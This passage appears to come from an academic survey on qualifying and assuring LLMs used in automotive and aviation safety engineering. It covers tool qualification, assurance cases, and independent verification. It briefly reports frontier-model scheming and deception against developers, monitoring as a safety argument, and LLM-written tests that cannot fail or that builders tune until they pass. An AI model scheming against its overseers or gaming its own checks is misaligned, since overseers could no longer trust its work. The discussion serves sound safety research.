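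Ji (2026), a systems engineer at Loughborough University, makes a more general case in *AI as Consumer and Participant*. The paper is about model-based systems engineering, in which engineers keep requirements and design in a linked model instead of separate documents. Ji thinks the worry about LLMs in regulated industries rests on a "category confusion" between the engineers' working record and the artefacts that an authority certifies. An LLM helps people write and query the record, but a named person is responsible for every statement that enters it. He points out that engineers in safety-critical fields already work with tools that nobody has certified on the inside, as long as qualified people verify the output within an approved process.

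This is a good answer to anyone who would ban LLMs because nobody understands how they work internally. Few engineers could explain how their compiler optimises a loop, either. But the distinction between record and certified artefact is less clear than Ji suggests. In aviation, the requirements are part of the certification evidence, and engineers derive the code from them. If the person who approves a requirement misses an error in it, that error can reach the aircraft.

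Ji's own example also shows how much depends on the human check. A sample model requires a vehicle to stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres on a poor road. When Ji asked Claude about the requirement, Claude correctly answered that it was unachievable, because stopping in that distance would take about 3.9 g of deceleration, more than tyres can provide on any surface. The sample model contained none of this reasoning, so the LLM had to supply it from its training. Ji warns that another version of the tool or another prompt could produce a different answer, and nothing in the record would show which is right. He wants engineers to record where each number comes from and whether it is a target or a verified figure.

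Both arguments therefore support using an unqualified LLM whose output people check in full. They give no reason to think that anyone could qualify an LLM for use without that check, although such use would save the most work. Full checking reduces the savings most for tasks like the clause finder's in the previous section, where an engineer can't spot an omission without redoing the work.

### Obstacles to qualifying a general-purpose model

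*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of successful qualification. Engineers at BMW and the University of Stuttgart examined the logic that switches a self-driving car to a backup when a component fails. They used NuSMV, an open-source model checker, to search the design's possible states for rule violations. They checked 48 single failures and 2,256 double failures, and found one case in which unusual timing could activate two operating modes at once.

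To rely on this result under ISO 26262, they had to qualify NuSMV. They treated it as a black box whose only function was to find violations. A false alarm would only waste their time, but a missed violation could leave a fault in the car, so they concentrated on misses. They deliberately put faults into the design, the communication links and the table of failure combinations to show that the tool would detect them. They also restricted who could use it. An independent review confirmed that the work complied with the standard.

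The same approach is harder with an LLM, partly because a general-purpose model has no fixed requirements. No document defines the correct answer to every prompt, whereas the correct behaviour of a model checker can be stated in a sentence. This is a strong objection to qualifying an LLM for general use, but no scheme requires that. A team can write requirements for its own use, such as "draft at least one scenario for every test condition in the regulation, with the correct speed, load and distance". It can then test the LLM on regulations for which engineers already have a complete list of test conditions.

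Variable output is a more serious problem. Tietz and colleagues consider determinism, meaning the same output for the same input, a prerequisite for qualifiable software. They argue that engineers can't achieve test coverage of a program unless they can reliably reach all its parts. A team might make an LLM repeatable by using fixed settings on a fixed computer, but that would solve only part of the problem. Engineers validate a conventional tool by trying a few examples from each group of similar inputs and assuming that the tool treats the rest of the group alike. In Munich, GPT-4o did far worse when the researchers changed only the order of the sensor requirements, which an engineer would treat as the same input. A repeatable LLM could therefore pass every validation case and still fail on a reordered version of one of them.

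Suppliers also disclose little about how they build their models. This doesn't necessarily prevent qualification under ISO 26262, since the BMW team validated a tool that others had developed. Aviation is stricter at the upper levels. FAS's *FTP1009*, a clarification from a forum on aeronautical software, explains that from TQL-1 to TQL-4, engineers must also qualify the tools used to develop or verify a tool if nobody verifies those tools' output. For an LLM, that could include the software that filters the training data and runs the training. An aircraft maker that buys access to a commercial model has no way to do this. Test drafting at TQL-5 is exempt, and FAS's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) confirms that TQL-5 doesn't require a separate qualification plan either. If an LLM ever qualifies in aviation, it will probably be at this level. Even so, Seres, who develops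 certification software at Astra Labs, described the DO-330 levels as "currently not feasible for LLMs" in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (2025).

Finally, an update can void the evidence. For conventional tools, *Impact of DO-178C on Software Tool Qualification* (Bhagat and Jingar, 2013) explores change impact analysis, which lets engineers reuse an earlier qualification by working out what a change affects. If a supplier alters only how a test tool prints its reports, the engineers can concentrate on the reports. A new LLM has different weights throughout, and the team can't tell from a list of changes which answers will differ, so it would have to repeat the whole validation. That may be tolerable if a program can score the answers, because most of the work is in preparing the reference cases, which the team does only once. But when models change every few months,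 the team has little time to build a record of successful past use, which is one of the four methods in ISO 26262.

### Narrowing, freezing and surrounding the model

One reply to these objections is to give the LLM a narrower task. Vector (2026), a German supplier of engineering software, has added to its test platform an LLM-based feature called Reqs2x that drafts unit tests from requirements. Vector built it from small agents with one defined task each, and says that this makes their behaviour predictable and easier to validate. A carmaker could narrow the braking task in the same way. Engineers would list the regulation's test conditions, and the LLM would only turn each condition into a scenario file. An omission would then be easy to spot, because there would be fewer files than conditions.

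Another reply is that a company can freeze the version by running the model on its own computers and deciding when to change it. In *Test Case Generation Using AI*, Fraunhofer IESE describes using an internal LLM to draft test cases from requirements, with a detailed prompt based on ISO 26262. The institute did so to keep the requirements confidential, but the same arrangement would let a company keep its validated version. The prompt needs freezing too, since it is part of the configuration. Freezing keeps the evidence valid, but the company misses later improvements, and the model remains sensitive to small changes in the input.

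The most promising reply is to qualify the workflow around the LLM. LHP, an engineering consultancy, treats the whole AI workflow as the tool and evaluates how likely it is to catch an error before anyone integrates the output. LHP insists on doing this evaluation explicitly before assuming that the workflow deserves TCL1. Conventional software offers a precedent. According to MathWorks' *ISO 26262*, the certification company TÜV SÜD qualified MathWorks' design and code-generation tools on the basis of a verification workflow. That workflow supports running the design model and the generated code on the same inputs and comparing the results, which can expose a mistranslation. The method would suit LLM-written braking code if the team had a trusted design model to compare it with. It is less useful for test scenarios, which have no second version to compare.

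*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) proposes an approach for railways, based on a system that checks data for European train control. An LLM makes proposals, a formal checker accepts or rejects them, and an engineer confirms the result. A log records each proposal with the checker's decision, as evidence for tool qualification under the railway software standard EN 50716. According to the paper, risks remain because the checker can't catch an error for which nobody has written a rule, and a wrong rule lets errors through. An LLM also helped to draft the catalogue of 147 rules, so the system's safety depends on the people who review them.

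Qualifying the checker does not remove this difficulty, because it only establishes that the checker applies its rules correctly. *Generation and Verification* (2026) compared LLM-generated code with code from production vehicles, using 822 examples from the car supplier AUMOVIO. The rule checkers found fewer violations of the automotive rules in the generated C code than in the engineers' code, which had an average of 2.45 coding-pattern violations per function. But code scores better on these checkers when it includes visible precautions, such as testing whether a pointer is empty before using it. Human programmers often leave out such a test because they know that another part of the program has already ruled the problem out, so a low count is weak evidence that code is safer.

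Test code has a similar weakness. In an example from Seres, an LLM's test of a temperature conversion function gets its expected answer by calling that same function. The two values always agree, so the test can never fail. In the braking project, such a test would run every line of the time-to-collision code, and a qualified coverage tool would correctly report this. To expose the test, engineers could insert a deliberate fault, as the BMW team did, and check whether the test fails, as a useful one would. The fault could be dividing by the car's own speed instead of the closing speed.

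Slotosch (2025), in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, extends the idea to the entire software development process under ISO 26262. AI tools would design the software, write the code and tests, and review the work. Conventional checks such as static analysis and code coverage would run between the steps, and people would intervene very rarely. Slotosch, a co-founder of Validas, calls the concept primarily theoretical. The results from AUMOVIO and the test that can't fail both give reason to doubt that static analysis and code coverage would be enough with so few people involved.

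### What companies had qualified by late 2026

As of late 2026, no company appears to have announced that it had qualified an LLM for safety-related work without a full check of its output. Some may have done so privately, since users are responsible for their own qualifications.

The nearest public case is NVIDIA's LLM-based requirements reviewer, described in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026). It flags problems in the software requirements of DriveOS, the company's operating system for vehicles, but cannot edit them. Di Miscio and Saracino divide the reviewer's operation into eight phases, only one of which consists mainly of LLM analysis, and examine how an error in each could spread. They tune the reviewer to flag too much because a missed defect is worse than a false alarm.

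Di Miscio and Saracino rate the reviewer TI2, since it could mask an error, and TD1, since they expect safeguards in the tool, workflow rules and later development work to catch its mistakes. The expected result is TCL1, so NVIDIA would not have to qualify the reviewer. In return, engineers must not use it as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate. This classification is reasonable as long as people review the requirements as thoroughly as they did before. However, Di Miscio and Saracino list complacency as a risk, and estimate that manual review alone would take tens of thousands of working days. A team under that pressure may rely on the reviewer for comparisons that nobody else makes, which would make TD1 hard to defend.

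Commercial products leave the LLM outside the qualified part. Vector subjects the output of Reqs2x to the same checks as human-written code. Elektroniktidningen's *AI skapar testfall från kravspecen*, a Swedish trade article, adds that customers must supply their own LLM and developers must approve each test case. TASKING advertises "certifiable" agentic AI for analysing embedded software, but "certifiable" refers to the software that customers hope to certify. Customers again choose the LLM, and developers take full responsibility for what it does.

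The certificates that do exist cover other things. Coco, a conventional tool that measures how much of a program the tests exercise, is certified for use up to ASIL D, according to Qt's *A Path Towards Audit-Readiness*. Qt also sells Axivion, a code analyser that can pass its findings to an LLM, but *Axivion for AI-Powered Workflows* stresses that the analysis itself uses no AI. In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI safety in road vehicles. The certificate covers the management processes of a development centre at the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng.

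More specific rules may follow. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, mentions a draft standard, ISO 22440, that has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. TÜV SÜD says the ISO 22440 series is still in development. For now, a carmaker that wants to qualify the LLM that drafts its tests has to convince an assessor under a clause written for compilers and test tools.

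## Third view: require an assurance case for each serious use

An engineer who rates an LLM TI2 and TD1 must have some reason to expect that people will catch its errors, but the rating doesn't show what that reason is. Supporters of the third view want the team to write it down in an assurance case for each use of an LLM that could contribute to serious harm. Otten and colleagues ask for something similar as one of several controls in their highest risk class. Under the third view, the argument determines which controls the team needs, and the team adds a check because a claim in the argument would lack support without it.

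### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case starts with a top claim, which must be either true or false. Engineers divide it into sub-claims that are easier to support, and keep dividing until each of the lowest claims rests directly on evidence, such as a test report or a calculation. At each step they explain why the sub-claims justify the claim above. They also describe the context in which the case applies, such as one car model on dry roads, and list their assumptions, for example that owners maintain their brakes.

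The result is usually a tree diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the claims are called goals, the steps between them strategies and the items of evidence solutions. GSN also has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has only the three elements in its name, so its users put the other explanations into the arguments. *Trusta* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2023) converts cases from both notations into the same kind of simplified tree, which suggests that the choice of notation matters little. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 sets minimum requirements for the structure and content of a case but prescribes no notation or level of quality, so a poor case can conform to it.

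Assurance cases for real systems can be very long. Chen and colleagues mention that a typical case in air traffic control has over 500 pages and refers to 400 other documents. An assessor has to find the gaps in all of this, which is much harder if the argument is loose.

### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a stricter kind of case. In current practice, sub-claims often only suggest that the claim above them is true. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above must be true. Suppose a team argues that the braking function is safe because it has dealt with each of 12 hazards. That follows only if there are no other hazards, so the team adds this condition as a side-claim and supports it separately, for example with a careful hazard analysis by a recognised method.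 If engineers can't make a step deductive, they have to mark the gap.

The same strictness applies to evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, separate what engineers have measured from the useful conclusion they want to draw. Their example comes from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in planes that had returned from combat. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engines had 1.11, so the fuselage seemed to need armour most. But the count left out planes that had crashed, so it showed where a plane could take hits and still return. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where there were no holes.

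To weigh evidence, engineers compare how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. With C for the claim and E for the evidence, one measure is

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

If the evidence is equally likely in both cases, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the evidence is worthless, even if there is a lot of it. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can often benefit from asking the question without putting numbers on it.

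A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a test run in which the car hit the dummy vehicle. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a badly calibrated speed sensor on the track. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference, such as using sound test runs that all took place in daylight to support a claim that also covers driving at night.

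While a defeater is unresolved, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. If the doubt is justified, the team changes the argument or the system. If the doubt is mistaken, the team records why. The team can also accept a minor doubt as residual, as long as such doubts don't add up to a serious risk. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten undecided warnings from a code analyser might be acceptable, but not a hundred. The case is complete when the team is confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

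This search is partly an answer to Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, who has long argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and she would rather they looked for ways it is unsafe. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, accept that the human judgement behind a case is prone to this bias, and consider sceptical debate the best defence.

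Supporters of eliminative argumentation come closer still to what Leveson wants. They list the reasons why the claim might be false and try to eliminate each one. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) demonstrates the method on adaptive cruise control, with any doubts that engineers can't remove kept in the case as residual risks. Engineers have also applied the method to the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage.

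The team that writes a case could still choose only doubts that it knows how to answer. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest that a different team might build a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. The second team has an easier job because it needs only one strong defeater. Outside reviewers can help too, but they usually take part only occasionally and mostly near the end, when changes are expensive.

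### A case for LLM-drafted braking requirements

Suppose a carmaker uses an LLM to draft the requirements for its braking function from Regulation 152 and the company's hazard analysis, and engineers then edit and approve the draft. The top claim of the assurance case is "LLM-drafted braking requirements do not add unacceptable risk". The context is one car model, one set of approved requirements and one edition of the regulation.

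The team must first decide what "unacceptable" means. It could compare the requirements with sets that engineers wrote by hand, but then it would have to know how many errors those contain. It chooses a stricter test and asks whether the LLM has introduced any error into the requirements or weakened any later check. The team then divides the claim according to how this could happen.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
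|---|---|
| Every relevant clause and hazard has a requirement | A table matching clauses and hazards to requirements |
| Every number and condition agrees with its source | An engineer's comparison with the regulation, and a fresh calculation of values such as the minimum time to collision |
| The function can meet all the requirements at once | A consistency check and simulator runs |
| Every requirement has a legitimate origin | A link to a clause, a hazard or a named engineer's decision |
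| Later checks are as strong as they would be without the LLM | Records that the test engineers worked from the regulation instead of the LLM's draft |

The argument from these five sub-claims to the top claim also needs a side-claim that an LLM can't add risk to the requirements in any other way. The evidence for this side-claim is an analysis of the drafting process, in which engineers ask what could go wrong at each step.

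During a review, an engineer from another project asks who compiled the list of clauses in the first table. The LLM did, just before it drafted the requirements. Every clause on the list has a requirement, but that would also be true if the LLM had overlooked a clause, because the clause would be missing from both the list and the draft. A full table is about equally likely whether or not the requirements cover every relevant clause, so it is almost no evidence that they do.

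The reviewer's question is an undercutting defeater, and until the team resolves it, neither the first sub-claim nor the top claim has support. Two engineers who haven't seen the LLM's list each write their own from the regulation. Both lists include the tests with a loaded vehicle, which the LLM left out, and this confirms the defeater.

The team adds the missing requirement, but this alone wouldn't strengthen the argument, since the LLM could have missed other clauses. So the team also rebuilds the table from the engineers' lists and rules that the LLM must never supply the list used to check its own draft. Both engineers could still have missed the same clause. A colleague compares their lists with the one for an earlier car and finds nothing new, and the team accepts this possibility as a residual doubt.

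All of this goes into the record. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends writing down the reason for each defeater, its possible impact and the assumptions behind it, so that if someone dismisses the defeater, later reviewers can check the reasoning. If the carmaker later sells the car in the United States, an engineer can see from the record that the lists cover only the UNECE regulation and that the first sub-claim needs new evidence.

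Almost all the evidence in this case concerns the requirements rather than the LLM. The case therefore remains valid when the supplier releases a new model, unless the team uses it to redraft the requirements. However, the engineers have to check every new set in full. A case for the drafting process would save more work because it could cover future sets, but it would need statistical evidence of how often the process lets errors through.

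### Understanding and paper exercises

The best argument for the third view is that writing an assurance case exposes hidden assumptions. In an ordinary risk review, the team might have seen a full table and approved the requirements. Tool qualification can also hide assumptions. NVIDIA's TD1 rating, for example, depends on reviews staying thorough. In an assurance case, that would be a claim that needs evidence, and someone could challenge it.

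Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, suggests that some of the difficulty of writing a case is useful, because people come to understand the system by working through that difficulty. He refers to a principle of British nuclear regulation under which a safety case is a way to demonstrate understanding. A written case also helps future engineers, who can read which doubts their predecessors considered and why they dismissed them, whereas the minutes of a review meeting may record only the decision.

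An assurance case can become a worthless formality, as the Nimrod aircraft's safety case did. After a Nimrod crash killed all 14 people on board, a review found that those who prepared the case had assumed the type was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork. A carmaker could easily make the same mistake after an LLM has drafted requirements for a year without obvious trouble. LLMs can also write plausible cases, which would make it even easier to treat the case as a formality.

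Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call this "paper safety". To avoid it, they propose starting the case at the beginning of development and updating it until the system goes out of use, so that it reflects the team's actual work on hazards and can still influence the design. In the braking project, the team would have written down the first sub-claim before anyone prompted the LLM, and would then probably have noticed that it needed an independent list of clauses.

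The Nimrod review went further and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. Defeaters bring some of that focus to an ordinary safety case, but they can become a formality too, because a team can invent trivial doubts that are easy to answer. Independent challenge is a better safeguard, especially from people who gain nothing if the project goes ahead, though the company or regulator still has to choose them.

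A search for defeaters can also produce too many. Bloomfield warns that almost anything might be a defeater, and that a long list can distract people from the key issues and take the place of thinking. He also tries a method biologists use to count fish to estimate how many defeaters are still missing. If one reviewer finds 20 defeaters, another finds 18, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 18 / 12 = 30. The reviewers have found 26 different ones, so about four are missing. When Bloomfield applied the method to lists from two LLMs, the estimate was around 70, but he calls it speculative. If both reviewers tend to miss the same defeaters, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

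### Can a case have a confidence score?

A safety manager with 40 cases to approve might want a percentage for each. Bloomfield and Rushby used to calculate one by multiplying together the team's confidence in each claim. If the carmaker's team is 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims and in the side-claim, the result is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. A more detailed case with 20 such claims would score only 36%. The team could even raise its score from 74% to 77% by deleting the sub-claim about later checks, although that would leave the argument incomplete.

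Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend this method for general use. Their new method accounts for how the sub-claims remove doubts about the claim above. Some sub-claims deal with separate parts of the problem, while others deal with the same doubts in different ways, in which case confidence can rise from one level to the next. Suppose an engineer and a checking program each have a 90% chance of detecting a wrong number in the requirements. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them detects it is 99%. If nobody knows how their mistakes are related, the team can rely on only 90%.

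Graydon and Holloway at NASA, the best-known critics of confidence scores, examined 12 methods and found that all could give implausible results. In one example, a team's confidence that its list of hazards was complete fell from 85% to 0.01%, yet the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that engineers should check the logic before they calculate anything, and they would reject a case with such a doubtful list straight away. With 85% confidence in the list and 90% in the other claims, their method gives 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5%, which is more believable.

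This is a good answer to the counterexamples, but the figures used in the calculation are still personal judgements. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to give an illusion of rigour. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recall the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about rubber seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the scores mainly for comparing arguments and finding weak points. A safety manager could reasonably use them to decide which sub-claim needs more work, but a pass mark of 95% would mean very little.

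Counting defeaters is simpler but no more reliable. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, describe a score that counts resolved defeaters out of the total, such as 9 out of 10. Nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved defeater should add, and the unresolved one may be the only one that matters. Diemert and colleagues also interviewed 19 practitioners and found them sceptical of reducing a nuanced assessment to a number.

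### What has carried over to machine learning

Engineers have already adapted safety cases to machine learning. The best-known method is AMLAS, from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York. It has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At the end of each stage, developers fill in a ready-made argument pattern with their own evidence.

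Much of the work is turning safety requirements into something engineers can measure. In one example, a car has to identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. For the machine-learning model, this becomes a rule that the box it draws around a pedestrian in an image may be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all of AMLAS to SMIRK, an experimental pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator, and published the complete case. AMLAS requires 34 pieces of safety evidence, and the case was large even though the team had kept SMIRK's operating conditions to a minimum. The team also found that simulated training images were particularly limited as negative examples, which teach the model what is not a pedestrian. This weakens the evidence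 that SMIRK would not brake for harmless objects on a real road.

A carmaker could use parts of AMLAS for an LLM that drafts requirements. The scoping stage would help it work out how a drafting error could affect the brakes, and the verification and deployment stages would help it plan tests of the LLM and its workflow. The data and training stages are a poor fit for a commercial model because customers have no access to its training data or training process. Hawkins and colleagues also concentrate on models that developers train once on labelled examples, and on the machine-learning component alone. They assume that the safety requirements given to the component are correct, and leave the rest of the safety case to show this.

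A later paper from York, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), takes a broader, whole-system approach. This suits LLMs used as engineering tools, because whether a missing clause ever affects a car depends on the reviewers and the tests as much as on the LLM.

Assurance 2.0 is harder to apply to the LLM itself. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works, and nobody understands an LLM that well. For systems in general, Bloomfield describes adding guards, which are simpler components that keep the system within safe limits. Engineers can then argue that the system is safe even if they have only limited knowledge of its other parts. In the braking case, the engineers' lists and the consistency check do a similar job. A team that understands its LLM less well has to rest more of its argument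 on such checks.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have also become interested in safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. Most of this work is about whether a model could cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) lists sixteen arguments that a developer could use and rates each for practicality, strength and suitability for very powerful models. Monitoring the model is among the three highest-rated arguments, but no argument gets full marks on all three criteria.

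Feakins and colleagues think much of this work has borrowed the name of the safety case without enough of its method. The usual argument is that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found no dangerous behaviour. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They also criticise a published template that links evidence directly to a claim without explaining why the evidence is sufficient.

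As an alternative, they sketch a GSN case for two hazards: a model that deceives its developers about its aims, and a model that helps people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, they look for controls during development, at release and afterwards. They also show how a developer could handle any remaining risk. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method reduced scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, from over 10% to under 1%. A developer could accept the remainder as residual risk, but would have to say so openly.

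Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They accept his criticism of cases that people write only to confirm a decision.

Even a convincing case from a frontier developer would be of limited use to the carmaker. Clymer and colleagues focus on harm that kills thousands of people or causes billions of dollars in damage. A model could be shown to be unlikely to cause harm on that scale and still omit the loaded vehicle from the braking requirements. The carmaker might use the developer's case as evidence about sabotage or security, but it would have to make its own argument about omissions and wrong numbers.

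*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the claims in AI safety cases by whether they assert that a system is safe outright, assert that it is safe only under certain constraints, or rest on the system's capabilities. Many arguments about frontier models rest on capabilities, for example that a model is unable to carry out a serious cyberattack. The carmaker's claim, by contrast, holds only under constraints, such as the independent list of clauses, so the evidence has to show that people respect them.

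The structure of an assurance case therefore carries over to LLMs fairly well, but there is less evidence that building one leads to better decisions. Bloomfield hypothesizes that searching for defeaters helps people understand a system better. A company could test this by giving two groups of engineers the same LLM-drafted requirements, with some clauses deliberately removed. One group would hold an ordinary review, the other would build an assurance case in the same number of hours, and the company would count the omissions each group found.

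## Fourth view: accept output only on independent evidence

In the assurance case for the braking requirements, the table of clauses was almost worthless as evidence because the same LLM had written both the draft and the list used to check it. Supporters of the fourth view apply this lesson to every artefact. They accept one if and only if evidence from an independent source shows that it meets its specification, and they don't much care whether a person, a conventional program or an LLM produced it.

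This view is attractive because tests and proofs of the braking code apply no matter who or what wrote it. Engineers can run them again on whatever the next model writes, and if the checks cover everything that matters, the engineers don't have to qualify the LLM as a tool. But it is hard to find checks that are really independent. Two LLMs trained on much the same text may make the same mistake, and so may two people.

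### What independence means in existing standards

The main standard on this subject is IEEE 1012, from the engineering association IEEE (2025). NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) takes its definitions from that standard. Verification provides objective evidence that a product conforms to its requirements, for example by testing whether the braking function reacts at the specified threshold. Validation provides evidence that the product solves the right problem and meets its users' needs, for example by asking whether that threshold is suitable for a wet road.

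NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation* describes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the checkers took no part in the development. Managerial independence means they answer to different managers and decide for themselves what to examine and how. Financial independence means the developers don't control the checkers' budget. NASA requires such checks for human spaceflight and for projects that cost more than $1 billion, among others.

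DO-178C is less demanding. For some of its objectives, someone other than an item's author must check it, but both can work for the same company. Rapita Systems, a supplier of test tools, counts 33 such objectives out of 71 at level A and 5 out of 26 at level D. Other counts are three lower at each level.

These rules are easier to apply to people than to LLMs. A second session with the same model has no memory of the first, so it resembles a colleague who took no part in the work. But it has the same training as the first session, while a colleague would not have exactly the same education and habits as the author.

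### Separate authors, shared mistakes

Engineers once hoped to get very reliable software through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each result. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a million uses.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two versions failed together.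 Given how often each version failed, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed together.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, so where the students studied did not explain the overlap. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame. One of their explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They stressed that they had tested only one application, and that N-version programming might still be useful even if it was less reliable than the theory predicted.

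*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with LLMs in place of the students. It used 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Changing the language often made no difference, as 81 of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points, although the specification referred to the smallest circle that contains them.

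Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and two better programs can usually outvote it. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173, so the benefit of voting among reasonably good programs was much smaller.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models, most of them small or older. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Varying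 the prompts made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted value. This makes voting less useful for the braking function, where many of the likely faults are at the limits, for example at 145 km/h or a closing speed of zero.

The same problem arises when an LLM writes the tests. Suppose one LLM writes the braking code, another writes the tests, and both omit the conversion from km/h to m/s. At 80 km/h, the code and the tests would both calculate a threshold of 5 seconds instead of 1.4. The tests would pass, and the car would brake far too early.

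### Separating the builder from the verifier

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose a way to organise independent checks when an agent writes the software. The agent often also writes the tests, repairs the code until they pass, and reports that the work is ready. Sion and April identify four gaps between what people want and what the software does in use.

| Gap | What may differ | Example in the braking project | Remedy |
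|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What people need and the written specification | The specification omits the loaded car | A person approves what the team must demonstrate, and the verifier reports ambiguities |
| Conformance | The specification and the program | The code's threshold is too low at 99 km/h | Independent verification |
| Evaluation | The tests the builder can see and the specification | The visible tests cover only 80 and 100 km/h | The builder never sees the verifier's tests |
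| Model | Assumed and actual conditions of use | The specification assumes a dry road | Incidents in use lead to new requirements |

Verifying the code against the specification shows only that the code conforms to it. If the specification doesn't cover the loaded car, the code can meet every requirement and still be wrong.

Sion and April assign the work to a builder, a verifier and a human. The builder writes the program, but the builder's own tests are never sufficient evidence. The verifier looks for violations of the program's guarantees but doesn't repair them, because that would give it a stake in the code. When it finds a violation, it gives the builder the input that caused the failure, the result and the guarantee violated, but not the test. The human decides whether to release the program.

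Sion and April also adapt the three sides of independence to agents. The verifier doesn't share the builder's conversation or reasoning, and it may be a different model. The builder's software can't start, configure or stop the verifier. They replace the separate budget with a separate incentive, because a verifier that developers reward for successful releases has the same reason as the builder to approve the code.

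Before anyone writes code, a person approves a "Verification Contract", which lists falsifiable guarantees for each requirement and the evidence each guarantee needs. A contract for the braking function might guarantee that the threshold is at least the minimum at every permitted speed, and require a proof of this. It might also record an open question, such as whether the same deceleration applies to a loaded car. The contract resembles the claims in an assurance case, but the builder can't adjust the claims to suit the finished program. Sion and April expect people to inspect the contract instead of the code, which an agent can produce faster than anyone can read.

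Verification then has two phases. In phase A, the verifier gets the specification, the contract and the program's interface, but not the code. It writes tests and general rules that the program must obey, and nobody may change them afterwards. This prevents the verifier from copying a mistake from the code. In phase B, it reads the code and adds tests for weak points. It might also deliberately insert faults, as the BMW team did with its model checker, to see whether the tests detect them.

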